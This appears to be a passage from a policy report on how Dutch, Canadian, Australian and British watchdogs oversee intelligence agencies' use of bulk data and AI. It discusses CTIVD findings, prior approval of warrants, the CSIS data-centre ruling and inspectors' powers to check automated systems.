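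The ministers rejected one recommendation outright, and it may be the most important one for AI. The committee wanted a method for deciding when to assess several datasets together, because analysts can combine what they find in them. The ministers answered that the rules call for separate assessments, and that joint ones would push harmless datasets into a stricter regime. That worry is reasonable if every dataset would be assessed together with all the others. But it is a poor reason to ignore a model built to combine particular datasets, such as vehicle registrations and flight records, because the agency could assess just that combination.

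Another recommendation concerned *data lineage*, a record of where each piece of data came from and where it went. The committee suggested that it could show which facts in an intelligence report rest on bulk data. An inspector who suspected that a flag was wrong could then find the assessments that had relied on it. The ministers agreed to study this but warned that the record could take a lot of storage.

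CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), published on 21 September after a separate inquiry into AI, found that both services were adopting AI and automated analysis faster than they were developing the necessary rules, safeguards and staff knowledge. There was no central direction or central overview of the systems. The Hague Insider's *Dutch watchdog warns intelligence services AIVD and MIVD are not fully in* (2026) lists analysing large datasets, summarising texts and mapping networks among the uses. The ministers sent parliament a response with the report, and the committee plans to agree with the services on how and by when they will report their progress.

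The missing overview weakens the committee's strongest power, which is to inspect any system, because the committee must first know which systems exist. Joop's *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*, an opinion piece that quotes the broadcaster NOS, argues that the missing overview also makes it harder to judge whether the services follow the rules. The committee had criticised the services in 2020 for not putting law and policy into practice, and it later concluded that they still had not done so.

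The exploratory inquiry was meant to map the uses of AI and estimate the risks to people's rights, so it did not measure how often any system was wrong.

A Dutch report on bulk interception, CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* (July 2026), is also relevant to the European judgment. It explains that selectors are only one of three tools that can directly filter intercepted data, along with general filter rules and "leads". A safeguard that covered only selectors would miss the other two, and a model could filter data through any of the three.

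### Does prior approval slow operations down?

The Dutch cabinet wants to rewrite the intelligence law so that the services can act faster against threats from Russia and China. Both oversight bodies call the proposal unbalanced and question its provisions on bulk data and automation, including AI, according to Dagblad010's *Forse kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026). The bill would create a single new oversight body, which the existing bodies say would have too little money and too few staff.

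The public figures give only limited support to the complaint about delay. The TIB reviews almost 100 requests a week and handles about 96 percent of them within a week of the minister's permission, so roughly 200 a year take longer. The figures exclude the time staff spend writing a request or waiting for the minister, which may well be the larger burden. Even a week can be too long when a hacker is moving through a network.

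A temporary law in force since July 2024 sets different rules for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. The head of a service can approve scouting a computer system without involving the TIB, and the CTIVD oversees the work as it happens, with binding powers. The CTIVD can also order the services to destroy certain bulk datasets if it finds a minister's extension unlawful, though the minister can appeal.

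Oversight of this kind might suit AI better than approval in advance, because a model can change many times after a judge has read its description. But the inspectors have to be ready when agencies can first use the power. The CTIVD started its binding oversight of scouting only in October 2025, fifteen months after the law took effect, although its ordinary oversight continued in the meantime.

### Canada and Australia

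Canada's most instructive case predates today's AI. From 2006 the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) ran a data analysis centre that used records collected under court warrants, including records about people who posed no threat. CSIS had not properly told the Federal Court, which issued the warrants, about the centre. The court learned of it from the annual report of the watchdog that inspected CSIS at the time, and ruled in October 2016 that keeping the data on people who posed no threat was illegal. CSIS then halted its analysis of the data.

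Parliament responded in 2019 with new rules on datasets and a new office, the Intelligence Commissioner. The commissioner, a retired judge, must approve some ministerial authorisations before they take effect, including those for foreign collection by Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). The commissioner reviews the written record and approves an authorisation if the minister's conclusions are reasonable.

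The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) inspects Canada's intelligence agencies and has a legal right to nearly all of their information. In its early years, however, NSIRA complained that it could not search the records of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) directly and so could not verify that it had received everything.

In 2022 NSIRA closely examined how Canada's border agency chooses air passengers for extra checks, partly with software that compares their travel data with sets of risk indicators. The reviewers looked at the indicators and the reasons on file for them. They found that the agency could not consistently justify its choices, which created a risk of discrimination, and that its records were not detailed enough to verify whether every selection was lawful. The agency agreed that it needed better records and a review of its practices. A machine-learning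 model would be harder to examine this way, because nobody writes down a reason for each pattern it learns.

Australia relies most heavily on inspection. Ministers approve intrusive surveillance by its intelligence agencies, generally without a judge. The Inspector-General can then enter the agencies' premises, search their records and compel witnesses to answer questions, though much of this work stays classified.

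In one public example from 2020, the Inspector-General checked whether the agencies had collected data from the government's pandemic contact-tracing app, and reported that they had done so incidentally while lawfully collecting other data. The inspectors found no evidence that any agency had decrypted or used the app data, and the agencies committed to deleting it. This shows that inspectors can check a specific claim about automated collection. The Inspector-General does not seem to have published a comparable check of an AI model's judgments.

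### Which powers have caught errors?

The evidence is strongest for giving overseers access to systems and internal records. Dutch inspectors found unlawful access and an exemption the services had made up for themselves, and Canadian reviewers found risk indicators with no adequate justification. A watchdog, not the court that issued the warrants, brought the CSIS analysis centre into the open. The agencies deserve some of the credit. Dutch ministers point out that the services had reported several of the access problems themselves, and MI5 reported its own failings, though late.

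The case for prior approval is weaker but has some merit. A judge's questions can improve an application, and the prospect of a refusal probably deters some bad ones, though both effects are hard to measure. In both the MI5 and CSIS cases, judges approved warrants without knowing what happened to the data afterwards. If an agency misdescribes a model, having a second person sign the warrant is unlikely to expose the mistake.

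Britain's technical advisers and its list of AI uses are promising, but no published report shows that they have helped catch a problem. Australia's inspectors have strong powers to compel evidence, but there is no public record of their using them on AI. Inspectors in both countries may have found problems and reported them in secret.

None of the four countries seems to have published how often an intelligence model's flags are wrong. The CTIVD could probably find out with the access it already has by checking a random sample of one system's flags. The services would first have to give it a complete list of their systems, and in September 2026 they did not have such a list.
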